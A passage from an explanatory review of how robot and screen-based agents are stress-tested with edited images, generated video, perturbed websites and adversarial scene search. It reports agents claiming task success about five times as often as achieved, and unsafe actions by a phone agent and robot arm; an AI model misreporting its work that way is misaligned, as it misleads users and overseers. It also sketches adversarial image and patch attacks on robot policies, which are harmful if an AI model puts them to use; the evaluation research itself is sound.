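Majumdar and colleagues tested the assumption on a robot arm that picked up blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit from a pink mat. An operator marked the target with a point on the overhead image, so the policies received no written instructions and the results don't cover changes in wording. The team trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and mat. One was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. The other was a hybrid that used conventional path planning to bring the gripper near the object and then switched to learned movements. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 attempts in unaltered scenes.

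The twelve altered conditions were red, green and blue light; red, green and blue table backgrounds; four distracting objects (a black trash can, a white one, a laptop and a candle); a person standing close to the table; and a different table height. RoboART made its predictions from 100 edited images per condition. The team then set up each condition physically and ran each policy in it at least 20 times, for more than 500 attempts in total.

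| Measure | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean error, real images | 20 points | 21 points |

The rank correlation compares the predicted order of the twelve conditions with the real one. It is 1 when the orders match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

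Raising the table by a few centimetres cut the policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. An engineer might have expected the opposite, since the demonstrations had included objects all over the mat. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would reduce success much more. The team simulated the extra height by zooming in on the table in the image, but their printed instructions for this edit also recolour the mat, so the new colour may account for part of the predicted drop.

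Twelve conditions give only a rough estimate of a correlation. If the conditions were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.7 would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the interval around 0.8 from about 0.4 to 0.9. They aren't independent, though, because a policy that struggles in red light may well struggle in green light too.

Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 19 points as roughly what one would expect from the noise in 20 attempts. That is reasonable for one condition, given how wide the interval from 20 attempts is, but less so for an average over twelve. If the predictions were perfect, the mean error from the noise in the attempts would be at most about

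0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.09,

or 9 points. The hybrid policy's error of 10 points is therefore about as good as this check could have shown. The diffusion policy's 19 points must include real mistakes in prediction.

The results also depend on the detector's settings. When the team varied k and the size of the reference set, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy. Only one of the 24 settings for the diffusion policy gave a value below 0.5. The headline figures are near the top of both ranges. A tester with a new policy would have no hardware results to help choose the settings, so the predictions would probably be somewhat less accurate.

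### Where the prediction errors come from

RoboART's predictions could be wrong because the edited images are unrealistic or because unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure. To distinguish these causes, Majumdar and colleagues ran the detector on real photographs from the altered conditions. The mean error doubled for the hybrid policy and rose slightly for the diffusion policy, whereas it should have shrunk if poor editing were the main problem.

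The team had only about 20 real photographs per condition, so this result doesn't show that edited images are better than real ones. With 20 images, the share flagged has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, compared with up to 5 for 100 images. The two tests also used different detector settings. For the diffusion policy, the standard threshold flagged most of the real images, so the team loosened it by entering a clean success rate of 80% instead of 65%. A fairer comparison would use the same settings for both tests and repeatedly draw random samples of 20 edited images.

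Still, the small sample probably doesn't explain the whole error. If noise of that size affected both the predictions and the real attempts, an otherwise perfect detector would have a mean error of at most about 13 points. The actual errors were 20 and 21 points, so better image editing alone is unlikely to make the predictions accurate.

How unfamiliar an image looks could sometimes be a poor guide to whether the robot fails. A patterned tablecloth might make every image unusual without affecting the grasp, or the first image might look ordinary and the arm might later knock the mug into the bowl. RoboART uses only that first image, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing images from several moments of an attempt.

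### Retraining on the predicted weaknesses

Ranking conditions is useful even when the predicted percentages are inaccurate, because developers can use the ranking to decide where to collect more data. RoboART predicted that blue light, the new table height and a blue background would hurt the hybrid policy most. The team recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of these conditions, which took roughly an hour per condition, and trained the policy further on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new.

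In those three conditions, the retrained policy succeeded two to seven times as often as before. It also succeeded two to five times as often under the other lights and backgrounds, for which it had no new demonstrations, and it improved slightly on the clean test. These multiples look large partly because the starting rates were low. For example, a policy that goes from 10% to 20% has doubled its success rate but still fails 80% of the time.

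The experiment shows that the new data helped, but not how much the choice of conditions mattered, because the team didn't train a comparison policy on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions. Varied lighting and backgrounds of any kind might have produced much of the improvement, especially since the policy also improved on colours that were not in the new data.

### From an edited image to a whole attempt

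RoboART never predicts a movement, so it can't show whether the arm would go round a new object or hit it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, including Majumdar, addresses this with a world model, a network that takes the current camera images and a sequence of planned arm positions and generates the frames the cameras should record next. The team built it by further training Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on robot recordings.

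To test a change, the team uses another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to edit a photograph from the overhead camera. A separate version of Veo 2 then generates matching images for the side camera and the two wrist cameras. The policy receives all four images and the instruction, and plans its next movement. The world model generates images of the result, the policy responds to them, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

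The policies were versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA model that controls two arms. The team first compared eight of them on five tasks in unedited scenes, using 80 scene-instruction combinations. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. The predicted success rates ranked the policies in nearly the right order.

For the edited scenes, the team used five of the policies and varied four axes.

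| Axis | Change | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A red, green or blue cloth on the table | Same |
| Small distractor | An unfamiliar soft toy, 8–10 cm in size | Same |
| Large distractor | An unfamiliar soft toy, 25–30 cm in size | Same |
| Object | An unfamiliar object, which the new instruction tells the robot to handle | Different |

The team then recreated the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could and ran the same policies there. The whole study, including the unedited scenes, took more than 1,600 attempts on real robots.

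### The rank-violation score

A tester choosing between policies mainly needs to know which is best, and a wrong order matters more when the policies are far apart. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures this. For two policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the violation V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the prediction puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The score takes the worst violation for each policy and averages these over all n policies:

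MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

Take three policies and two sets of predictions, all in per cent.

| Policy | Real success | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| Q | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| R | 50 | 20 | 25 |

The first prediction puts Q ahead of P, although P is really 20 points better. The worst violation is 0.20 for P, 0.20 for Q and zero for R, so the score is 0.40/3, or 0.13. The second prediction reverses Q and R, which are only 10 points apart, and gets a better (lower) score of 0.07. However, predictions of 8%, 6% and 5% for P, Q and R would score a perfect zero, because MMRV does not measure how far the predicted rates are from the real ones.

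Choromanski and colleagues also used the score to compare the four axes for a single policy, the one that did best on unedited scenes. The video model predicted that the soft toys would harm performance the least, the coloured cloths more, and the new objects the most. Compared with the real attempts, these predictions had a rank-violation score of 0.06 and a linear correlation of 0.86. With four axes, a score of 0.06 could come from reversing the order of two whose real success rates differ by 12 percentage points.

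If each axis contributes one point, the correlation is based on only four points. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would show a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time. Further support comes from comparing the five policies, whose predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated, especially for the background and the distractors. With new objects, every policy did so badly that they could hardly be ranked.

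The video model consistently underestimated success in both ordinary and edited scenes. It could help a developer choose the better of two policies or find the most damaging change, but the developer couldn't tell from a predicted success rate of 60% whether the robot meets a requirement of 80%.

Unlike an anomaly score, a generated video can also suggest why a policy fails. When instructed to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the arm in the video moved toward a banana. Many of the failures with new objects followed this pattern. Similarly, OpenVLA-OFT tended to deliver the soup in simulation when told to fetch the butter.

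### Looking for unsafe behaviour

Generated video can also test situations that would be risky to set up with a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues created scenes that contained a hazard, such as a sharp object or a person's hand near the arm. They left out requests whose wording alone was plainly dangerous, since a separate safety filter could block those before the robot moves. In the remaining scenes, the hazard was clear only from the request and image together, and the request left some choice open, such as which object to pick up or where to put it. Another Gemini model checked each scene against these requirements.

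In the published examples, the policy carried out the request without dealing with the hazard. It closed a laptop while an object still lay on the keyboard, and it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The team recreated the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

This shows that the method can find real problems before anyone is at risk. It doesn't show how common those problems are, because the team reports selected examples and no failure rate, or how many unsafe behaviours the video model misses. To estimate the number missed, testers would also have to recreate scenes in which the video looked safe.

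### What edited images get wrong or leave out

Some errors come from the editing. A prompt for blue light can tint the whole table but leave the shadows where they were, whereas a real lamp would change them too. The policy may perform better or worse on the edited image than in the real scene.

RoboART also edits each camera's image separately. If the tester adds a trash can, its shape or position in the overhead view may not match the wrist camera's view. If they don't match, no real scene could produce both images, and that alone may make the pair unlike the policy's training data. The Veo method generates the other views from the edited overhead image, which should reduce such conflicts, but the model has to infer anything the overhead camera can't see. Reconstructing the scene in 3D, as PolaRiS does with real rooms, would let every view come from the same geometry.

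Other changes don't appear in an image. A full metal bottle and an empty one can look identical, so RoboART would make the same prediction for both, even if the arm can lift only the empty one. Images also don't show a worn gripper pad or the delays between command and movement that worsened every model's performance in LIBERO-MOR. A video model doesn't help much, because it can only infer the bottle's weight from its appearance. A physics simulator lets the tester set the weight directly, although its images may look less realistic.

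Generated videos can also break the laws of physics. In one Veo rollout, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Choromanski and colleagues say that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and a grasp's success often depends on contact. Their rollouts lasted only eight seconds, too short for many household tasks.

### Newer video simulators

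Several teams have since tried to make generated rollouts more reliable. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to fill in one camera's view from another, so that the views agree. It also trains the model to infer from the generated frames which movement the arm made. If that movement differs too much from the one the policy requested, the program stops the rollout before the error can grow. The robot's task was to clear a table, putting utensils in one container and trash in another. People scored real and generated videos without knowing which was which.

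Across seven policies, the predictions correlated with real results at 0.929 and had a rank-violation score of 0.119. Without the training on matching camera views, the correlation fell to 0.802, which suggests that disagreement between cameras distorts predictions.

The 0.929 correlation is less impressive than it sounds. It combines three scores for each policy: whether the arm went for the right object, lifted it and placed it correctly. For every policy, the first score was the highest and the last was the lowest. A model that gave all seven policies the average real success rate for each criterion would reach a correlation of 0.76 with the published rates.

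Tseng and colleagues also tried a task absent from the video model's training data, in which the two containers swapped roles. The correlation fell from 0.984 on the familiar task to 0.870 on the swapped one, and the rank-violation score rose from 0.022 to 0.171. The objects and table stayed the same, so this tests a new goal rather than an edited scene.

When the team fed the video model the movements recorded on the real robot, the correlation on the swapped task was 0.962. Replaying recorded movements is easier because the policy never has to respond to a faulty generated image. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but it also used only the first image and a given sequence of actions for each session. Someone has to run the robot in the altered scene to get such recordings, which is the work the tester hoped to avoid.

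Automated scoring saves further effort. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) let the policy respond to the generated images, used a vision-language model to score the videos, and reported a correlation of 0.989 with real-world results. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such a prediction can be wrong because the video is inaccurate or because the model scoring it accepts a failure or rejects a success.

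### Do video models react enough to a changed scene?

Veo underestimated success, but other video models tend to overestimate it. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three robot policies did tasks such as putting a banana in a box, and both video models tested made the tasks look easier than they were. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly higher scores in its generated world than in reality. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one reason is that the video may show the object in the gripper even when the grasp fails. Extra training reduced DreamTrue's mean error, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *ProWorld* (2026) trains on simulated failures for the same purpose.

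This bias may grow as conditions become less familiar, which would make it harder to correct than a constant bias. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to OpenVLA's movements, and its video model greatly overestimated how often the noisy versions succeeded, though it still ranked them correctly. A policy in an unfamiliar scene may also make unusual movements. If the video model then wrongly shows the policy succeeding, it will underestimate how much the change to the scene lowers the success rate.

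Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested this more directly with seven video models. They moved, turned or resized an object in RoboTwin's physics simulator and looked for small changes that made a policy's success rate fall by at least 30 points. They chose 60 pairs of scenes that differed by such a change and ran the same policies on them in each video model. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95%), the video model underestimated the difference in success rate.

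In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate measured in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the video models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

The 95% figure partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. When the true drop is close to 100 points, almost any error makes the prediction too small. How often the models got the direction right is a fairer measure, and the best model for each type of change did so in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. When the team reran the physics simulator, its results matched the earlier ones at least 95% of the time.

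Each scene came from the simulator, not an image editor, so editing mistakes can't explain these errors. The video models didn't respond properly to changes that should have been visible in the images. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Veo, and they used a simulator, not a real robot, as their reference, so the Veo results may still hold. But the Veo study mostly covered broad categories of change, such as a new background. A model could rank those correctly and still miss the angle at which a particular grasp stops working.

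Agreement with real robots also depends on which policies the team used to check it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated world. A developer who retrains a policy therefore needs to recheck the predictions on the robot. That check should include some changes that the model predicts are harmless, because testing only the predicted failures would reveal false alarms but not the failures the model missed.

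## Altered web pages and single-image tests

An altered web page is still a working program that responds to the agent's clicks, so no model has to predict its response the way a video model predicts how an altered scene will respond to a robot. On a screen, the running example might become "add bananas to my shopping list". The agent should still add the bananas if a tester switches the app to a dark theme, moves its buttons or interrupts the agent with a pop-up.

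### Resets, page checks and changed tasks

Testers can reset a screen-based test by reloading a saved copy, whereas in a physical scene they have to put objects back by hand, which leaves them slightly out of position. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar and a shop, and stored all their contents and appearance settings in editable text files. Every run starts from a fresh copy of these files, so an unaltered run and an altered run differ only in what the tester changed and in the agent's own randomness.

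Scoring is easier too. The program compares the complete state of the apps with a target state, and the agent succeeds only if the two match. Unlike LIBERO's checker, this one also catches side effects, so an agent that adds bananas but also deletes the milk fails. Such a strict check can also reject harmless differences, such as a capital letter, unless the tester allows for them.

A drawback of exact resets is that a script can complete tasks by replaying recorded actions, without using any information from the screen. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful runs. On OSWorld, the script completed 71.1% of tasks and the model 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, the script completed 41.5% and the model 32.7%.

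The script can beat the model because it needs only one success from several recorded attempts. If the model completes task i with probability pᵢ and the team records k attempts, the script's chance on that task is

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

If the model completes a task half the time, three recordings give the script an 87.5% chance of success. The lookup program on LIBERO exposed a similar weakness, but it at least compared camera images.

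The script usually fails when the page varies. D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld, a set of 15 phone apps in which each run changes the stored data, visual theme and starting screen. The model completed 45.7% of those tasks, compared with 6.9% for the script.

But changing a page may also change the task. If the tester replaces the contents of a shopping list, the new list may already include bananas, so an agent asked to add them succeeds by doing nothing. If the app switches to German, an instruction to press "Add" refers to a button that no longer exists. New prices in a shop can change which product is the right answer to "buy the cheapest bananas". D'Oro and colleagues therefore check every configuration automatically before using it, to make sure that the task is possible, fits the data already in the app and is not complete at the start.

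### Six changes to ten websites

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by writing the tasks before building the websites. They broke each of 149 tasks into steps and listed the pages, actions and stored data each step needed. An automated system then built ten websites around those lists, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and people checked the sites and made small corrections. Every task can therefore be completed on the clean site.

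The team altered the sites in six ways, one at a time, and did not change the instructions. The scrambled layout and the cluttered page code affect what the agent perceives. The double-click changes alter what a control means, and the failed actions and pop-ups disrupt execution. The table shows results averaged across eight models.

| Setting | What changes | Agents' score (%) | Agents' steps | People's steps |
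|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9 | 62 | 7.0 |
| Scrambled layout | Text changes size; elements rotate or move | 45.8 | 64 | 7.0 |
| Cluttered page code | Hidden decoys and broken-up text | 49.8 | 64 | 7.0 |
| Failed actions | Actions fail with probability 0.35 | 46.1 | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0 | 73 | 9.7 |
| Double click, announced | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3 | 87 | 7.8 |
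| Double click, unannounced | The same, without the notice | 26.2 | 91 | 7.7 |

The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field, so an agent gets partial credit for an unfinished task. On the clean sites, scores ran from 43.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 61.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. With unannounced double clicks, they ran from 20.5% to 33.7%.

The clean scores are surprisingly low. Computer science graduate students completed every task in an average of seven steps, while the agents averaged 62 steps and passed about half the checkpoints. In 58% of clean runs, the agent repeated the same action consecutively at least once. Most of the models date from 2025, and the software that connected them to the browser may also have held them back. Because these agents were already struggling without the perturbations, stronger agents might lose a different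 share of their success.

The failed actions provide a rough test of whether agents notice when a click does nothing. If each action works 65% of the time and a person repeats the ones that fail, a seven-step task should take about 10.8 steps (7/0.65). The students took 10.3. The agents' runs grew by only 7%, and their scores fell by eight points. The agents probably missed many of the failures, although some runs may have ended early for other reasons.

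A required double click is a behaviour-changing perturbation in Anwar and colleagues' sense. The goal stays the same, but the familiar action no longer achieves it, so a larger drop than for a scrambled layout is to be expected. More striking is how little the agents adapted. One repeated the same action 92 times in a row, and with a limit of 100 steps, an average of 91 means that many runs must have ended at or near the limit. A notice on the page raised the average score by only five points, though it gave Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about ten points each. (The published prompt abbreviates its list of actions and shows no double click, but those gains suggest that the agents had some way to perform one.)

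The agents also judged their own work poorly. In the worst setting, they claimed success 5.3 times as often as they achieved it, so at least four in five of those claims were false.

The students' perfect scores are good evidence that the altered tasks remained possible. The evidence is weaker for tasks with cluttered page code, because people see only the finished page, while the agents also received the code, which can contain decoys that people cannot see.

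### Themes, languages and interruptions

Appearance can matter much more than the StressWeb averages suggest. Ullrich and colleagues ran seven agents on 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. The versions included a dark theme, a hard-to-read script font and German text. Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, averaged 63% success in its best version and 4% in its worst. Each average comes from at most 45 runs, three per task, and has a standard error of about seven points, so chance can't explain the gap. However, some versions contain deliberately misleading text, so they aren't ordinary redesigns.

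*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of interruptions, with 42 types on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. In a pilot study, people completed a sample of the altered tasks to confirm that the tasks were still possible. GPT-5.5 judged the agents' runs and agreed with human judges on the outcome in 94% of the pilot cases.

| Type of noise | What it does | Relative loss of success | Change in actions |
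|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Delays the page or interrupts, as a phone call does | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Logical | Adds misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Behavioural | Alters how controls respond | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Visual | Covers, resizes or restyles the page | 16.0% | 1.15 |

The last column gives the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's altered run into its clean one, divided by the number of actions in the clean run. A value of 1.15 means the edits outnumber those actions by 15%.

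These losses probably understate the harm, because an agent passed a task if any one of three attempts succeeded. Suppose noise cuts an agent's chance of success per attempt from 50% to 30%, a relative loss of 40%. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts then falls from 87.5% to 65.7%, a relative loss of only 25%. D'Oro and colleagues argue against such scores for screen agents, since every attempt changes the state of the app and a user needs success on the one attempt that counts.

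Phone agents with the same score on clean screens can perform differently when noise is added. Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent each completed 14 of the 35 phone tasks on clean screens. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine and AppAgent completed three. AppAgent also took an unsafe action, or caused an unsafe result, in nearly half of its noisy runs but in none of its clean ones.

### Questions about one altered image

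A complete task can take dozens of calls to a model, whereas a question about a single image takes one. For example, a tester can photograph a table, dim the picture and ask the model which object is to the left of the bowl. No robot has to move, so it is practical to repeat the test with hundreds of alterations.

In VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of alteration in 133 settings to 869 general questions from the benchmark MMBench and 532 exam-style questions from MMMU-Pro. The largest losses on MMBench, up to 34 points, came from resampling and warping the image. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than all but three of the 42 graded distortions did at full strength. However, the team kept the original answers. If a question asks which of two objects is higher, the flip reverses the correct answer, and a model that reads the image properly is marked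 wrong.

The team also removed the image altogether, which works like the blank-instruction test for robots. It then divided the loss from each alteration by the benefit of having the image:

relative corruption error = (clean − altered) / (clean − no image) × 100%.

A value of 100% means the alteration removed everything the image contributed. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with the image and 40.2% without it, so the image contributed about 48 points. On MMMU-Pro the image contributed only about 7 points, with scores of 31.5% with it and 24.4% without. The model's average MMMU-Pro score was about half a point higher on altered images than on clean ones, but this isn't evidence of robust vision, because the model was barely using the images and altering them could do little harm.

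*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on scenes that a robot might encounter. About 2,900 of its 7,183 examples come from existing datasets, 2,600 are edited images and 1,700 are other photographs. The difficulties are grouped by physical cause: surface material, viewpoint, lighting, or the shape and arrangement of objects. Annotators checked each edited image and redrew the label if the edit had moved or hidden the target.

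The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1% overall, and GPT-5.5 scored 46.2%. These totals are low partly because of the scoring rule. In nearly half the examples, the model must locate a target object, and when the answer is a box, its overlap with the correct box must be at least 95% of the area that the two boxes cover together. A box 100 pixels square fails if it is two pixels off in both directions, and a gripper seldom needs that much precision. GPT-5.5 reached 50% overlap in 80.3% of box questions but 95% overlap in only 15.0%. The team also limited each answer to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

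Comparing scores on the same questions before and after editing is more informative. The Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, and the Qwen3.5 models from 53.5% to 36.8%. The InternVL3.5 models fell only from 10.0% to 9.9%, but their scores were already too low to fall much further.

### Keeping only the questions a model fails

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the work of building a single-image test. GPT-5.4 turns a written test design into image prompts, questions and reference answers, and image generators produce or edit the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash then tries each question, and the program discards the ones Gemini answers correctly. People check the rest, correct the wording or the answer, and repair small defects in the picture.

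The resulting test has 600 images and 1,000 questions about things that conflict with expectations. The images include a toaster in a laboratory, a furry mug and a chair with five legs. For a question about what is inside a closed box, the right answer is that the picture doesn't show it. Six models scored between 17.8% and 31.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest.

Because of the filter, these scores don't estimate how often a model misreads unusual pictures. Suppose the program generates 1,000 valid questions and the filtering model answers 90% correctly. The finished test keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, so it scores 0% if it gives the same answers again.

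Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. If 30 of the 1,000 have a wrong reference answer, a model that reads 90% of the images correctly will appear to fail about 27 of those and make 97 real mistakes on the others. More than a fifth of the remaining questions are faulty, which is why the human check is essential.

Gemini scored 52% on unusual materials and 26% on miscounted parts, even though the filter was supposed to keep only questions it had failed. Its answers may vary from run to run, or the reviewers' corrections may have turned some of its wrong answers into right ones. Either way, one failed attempt did not reliably predict whether the model would fail the finished question.

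Lan and colleagues also edited real photographs in the same way to test whether generated pictures were the problem. Gemini correctly answered 6 of 20 counting questions about the photographs, compared with 26 of 100 about generated pictures. These rates are reassuringly similar, but the 95% interval for 6 out of 20 runs from about 15% to 52%, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

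### When image scores and task success disagree

A single-image score doesn't determine how an agent will do on a whole task, because it leaves out what happens after a mistake. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and it notices and undoes a mistake with probability r before trying again. Its chance of eventually getting one step right is p + (1 − p)rp + …, which adds up to p/(1 − r(1 − p)). Its chance of completing the task is therefore

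[ p / (1 − r(1 − p)) ]ⁿ.

When the chance of getting each step right is p = 0.9, an agent that never recovers from a mistake completes 35% of ten-step tasks, while one that corrects 80% of its mistakes completes 80%. Both agents would score 90% on a test with one question per image.

In practice, agents can often recover easily. A robot that can't make out the banana can move its wrist camera closer, and a screen agent can close a pop-up or scroll. Editing the original image can also help. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu and colleagues had a program identify what was wrong with each image and edit it before Qwen3-VL-4B answered, which raised the model's score from 43.2% to 49.0%. A new camera view could help more because it can show something the original image didn't contain.

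The visual noise in *RealGUINoise* fits this account, since it reduced success the least but changed the agents' actions the most. Self-Operating Computer had the highest success rate under noise, but its actions also differed the most from those in its clean runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that it kept finding its target again and revising its actions. But two clean runs of the same agent would also differ, so a tester would need to measure that difference to know how much of the change the noise caused.

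A single misreading can also ruin a long task. If the agent opens the wrong person's shopping list, it can add the bananas to the wrong list even if every later click is correct. A question about one image also tends to point the model to what matters, whereas an agent has to work that out for itself. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the clean MMBench questions correctly but completed only 47.5% of the phone tasks in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026). The two tests use different material, so the gap can't be due entirely to the length of the tasks.

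Park and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison because the researchers scored both individual steps and whole tasks for the same models. They filled phone apps with content for different user profiles and gave the agents the same kinds of task for each profile. UI-TARS-1.5, a model built for operating screens, achieved 79.7% of the intermediate goals it reached on screens common to all users and 65.4% of those it reached on personalised screens. If a task had one goal of each kind and the two were independent, the model would complete it 52% of the time (0.797 × 0.654). The model actually completed 48.5% of the tasks.

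An agent can also get better at individual steps without becoming more dependable. After Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on example runs, its success rate rose by 17.7 points on the goals common to all users but by only 7.6 points on whole tasks. The share of task types that it completed for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. Further training that rewarded success on the personalised screens raised that share to 27.5%.

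These step scores come from live runs, not from questions about single images. To compare the two kinds of test directly, a tester could save the altered screens from complete runs, ask the same model what each one shows, and check whether its wrong answers are about screens from the failed runs.

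## Adversarial search for failures

SABRE kept a question only if one model got it wrong. An adversarial search similarly keeps whole scenes or instructions that cause failures, but it also uses each failure to decide what to try next.

For the banana task, a search might start with small random changes to the usual scene. If the arm fails a little more often when the bowl is near the edge of the table, the next batch will contain more scenes like that, with various lamp and camera positions. After a few hundred rollouts, the tester may have a scene that looks normal but makes the arm grab the mug three times out of four. A designer who changes one axis at a time would probably never try that combination.

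### Plausible scenes and attacks on the image

Some searches change only things that vary in ordinary use, such as the position of a bowl or lamp, or the user's wording. The failures they find could happen to a user by accident. Other searches alter individual pixels or design a patch to place in the camera's view, and the failures they find normally require an attacker.

Neural networks can respond very differently to two images that look identical to a person. Pan et al. (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, note that this weakness extends to systems that make a sequence of decisions, and that the security of the robot policies they study is still poorly understood. Some attacks require access to the model itself because they use its gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. *Hidden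 in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes these from attacks that only submit images and instructions and observe the resulting actions. Keeping a model's weights private doesn't rule out an attack of the second kind. ASCII.jp (2026) reported on RoboSpoof, a November 2026 test of 900 trials on five models. Robocurve found that attempts at hazardous tasks rose from 27% with unaltered camera images to about 88% with blurred ones and 97% with altered ones.

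### How Q-DEG searches for scenes

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents Q-DEG, a search over plausible scenes. Q-DEG describes a LIBERO scene with 25 continuous numbers: ten for the positions of the objects on the table, six for the position and direction of the camera, and three each for the position of the light, the colour of the table and the colour of shiny reflections. The instruction stays fixed.

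Changing these numbers freely could change the task. For example, the instruction "pick up the bowl next to the plate" no longer fits a scene where the two are far apart. A repair step therefore finds the smallest change to the numbers that restores the required relations between objects. A penalty proportional to the squared size of the repair also steers the search away from invalid scenes.

The policy then attempts the repaired scene four times. The scene's score F is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if all four fail, so the possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. One success proves that the scene is possible and gives Zhao and colleagues a recording for later training.

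This rule discards impossible scenes, but it also discards possible ones that the policy can't handle. If a policy's true failure rate on a scene is 90%, it has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing all four times, which gives the scene a score of zero. In WorldFailBench, a policy never succeeded with a bottle that had been turned 20 degrees, so that scene would always score zero. Q-DEG therefore looks for scenes near the limit of what a policy can do. A tester who wants the worst reliable failures needs another way to check whether a scene is possible.

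A search that rewarded only F would tend to produce many versions of the same failure. To prevent this, Q-DEG keeps an archive sorted by how each scene looks to the policy. It takes the policy's embedding at the start of each attempt, averages over the four attempts and reduces the result to two numbers, which place the scene in one cell of a 100 × 100 grid. Each cell has a threshold t that starts at zero. A scene earns F − t, minus any penalty for repair, and the threshold then becomes

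0.9t + 0.1 · max(F, t).

Suppose a scene lands in an empty cell and three out of four attempts fail. The scene earns 0.75, and the cell's threshold rises to 0.075. After ten such scenes in the same cell, the threshold is 0.49 and the next one earns only 0.26. A scene with two failures out of four earns 0.5 in an empty cell, so the search now gains more from scenes that land there.

An optimiser called CMA-ES chooses the scenes. It samples eight at a time from a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 numbers and shifts the distribution towards the scenes that earned the most. When no scene in a batch earns anything, it restarts from a scene in the archive.

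The grid is a rough measure of variety because the two numbers capture only about half of the variation in the embeddings. Two scenes that the policy represents quite differently can share a cell.

### What the archive adds

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random variation around the usual scene and with CMA-ES rewarded only for failures. They ran each method on the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks with a budget of 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes, and counted the scenes in which the policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once.

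Random variation found few such scenes for OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅, the two stronger models. The failure-only search found about as many as Q-DEG for OpenVLA-OFT and π₀-fast, but fewer for π₀.₅. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied for all three models. The team measured variety with a separate vision network, so Q-DEG's lead didn't come merely from maximising the measure used to judge it.

The random baseline stayed very close to the usual scene, which made it easy to beat. The team also tried sampling evenly across the whole valid range, but the policies then failed so consistently that only 179 scenes counted for π₀.₅, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π₀-fast. Random variation with an intermediate spread might have come closer to Q-DEG.

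The team then trained each model further on its own successes in the scenes that each method had found, using the shortest successful attempt per scene. They held out 20% of the scenes for testing. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Test scenes | Before | After random | After failure-only | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-fast | Clean | 96.8 | 68.6 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
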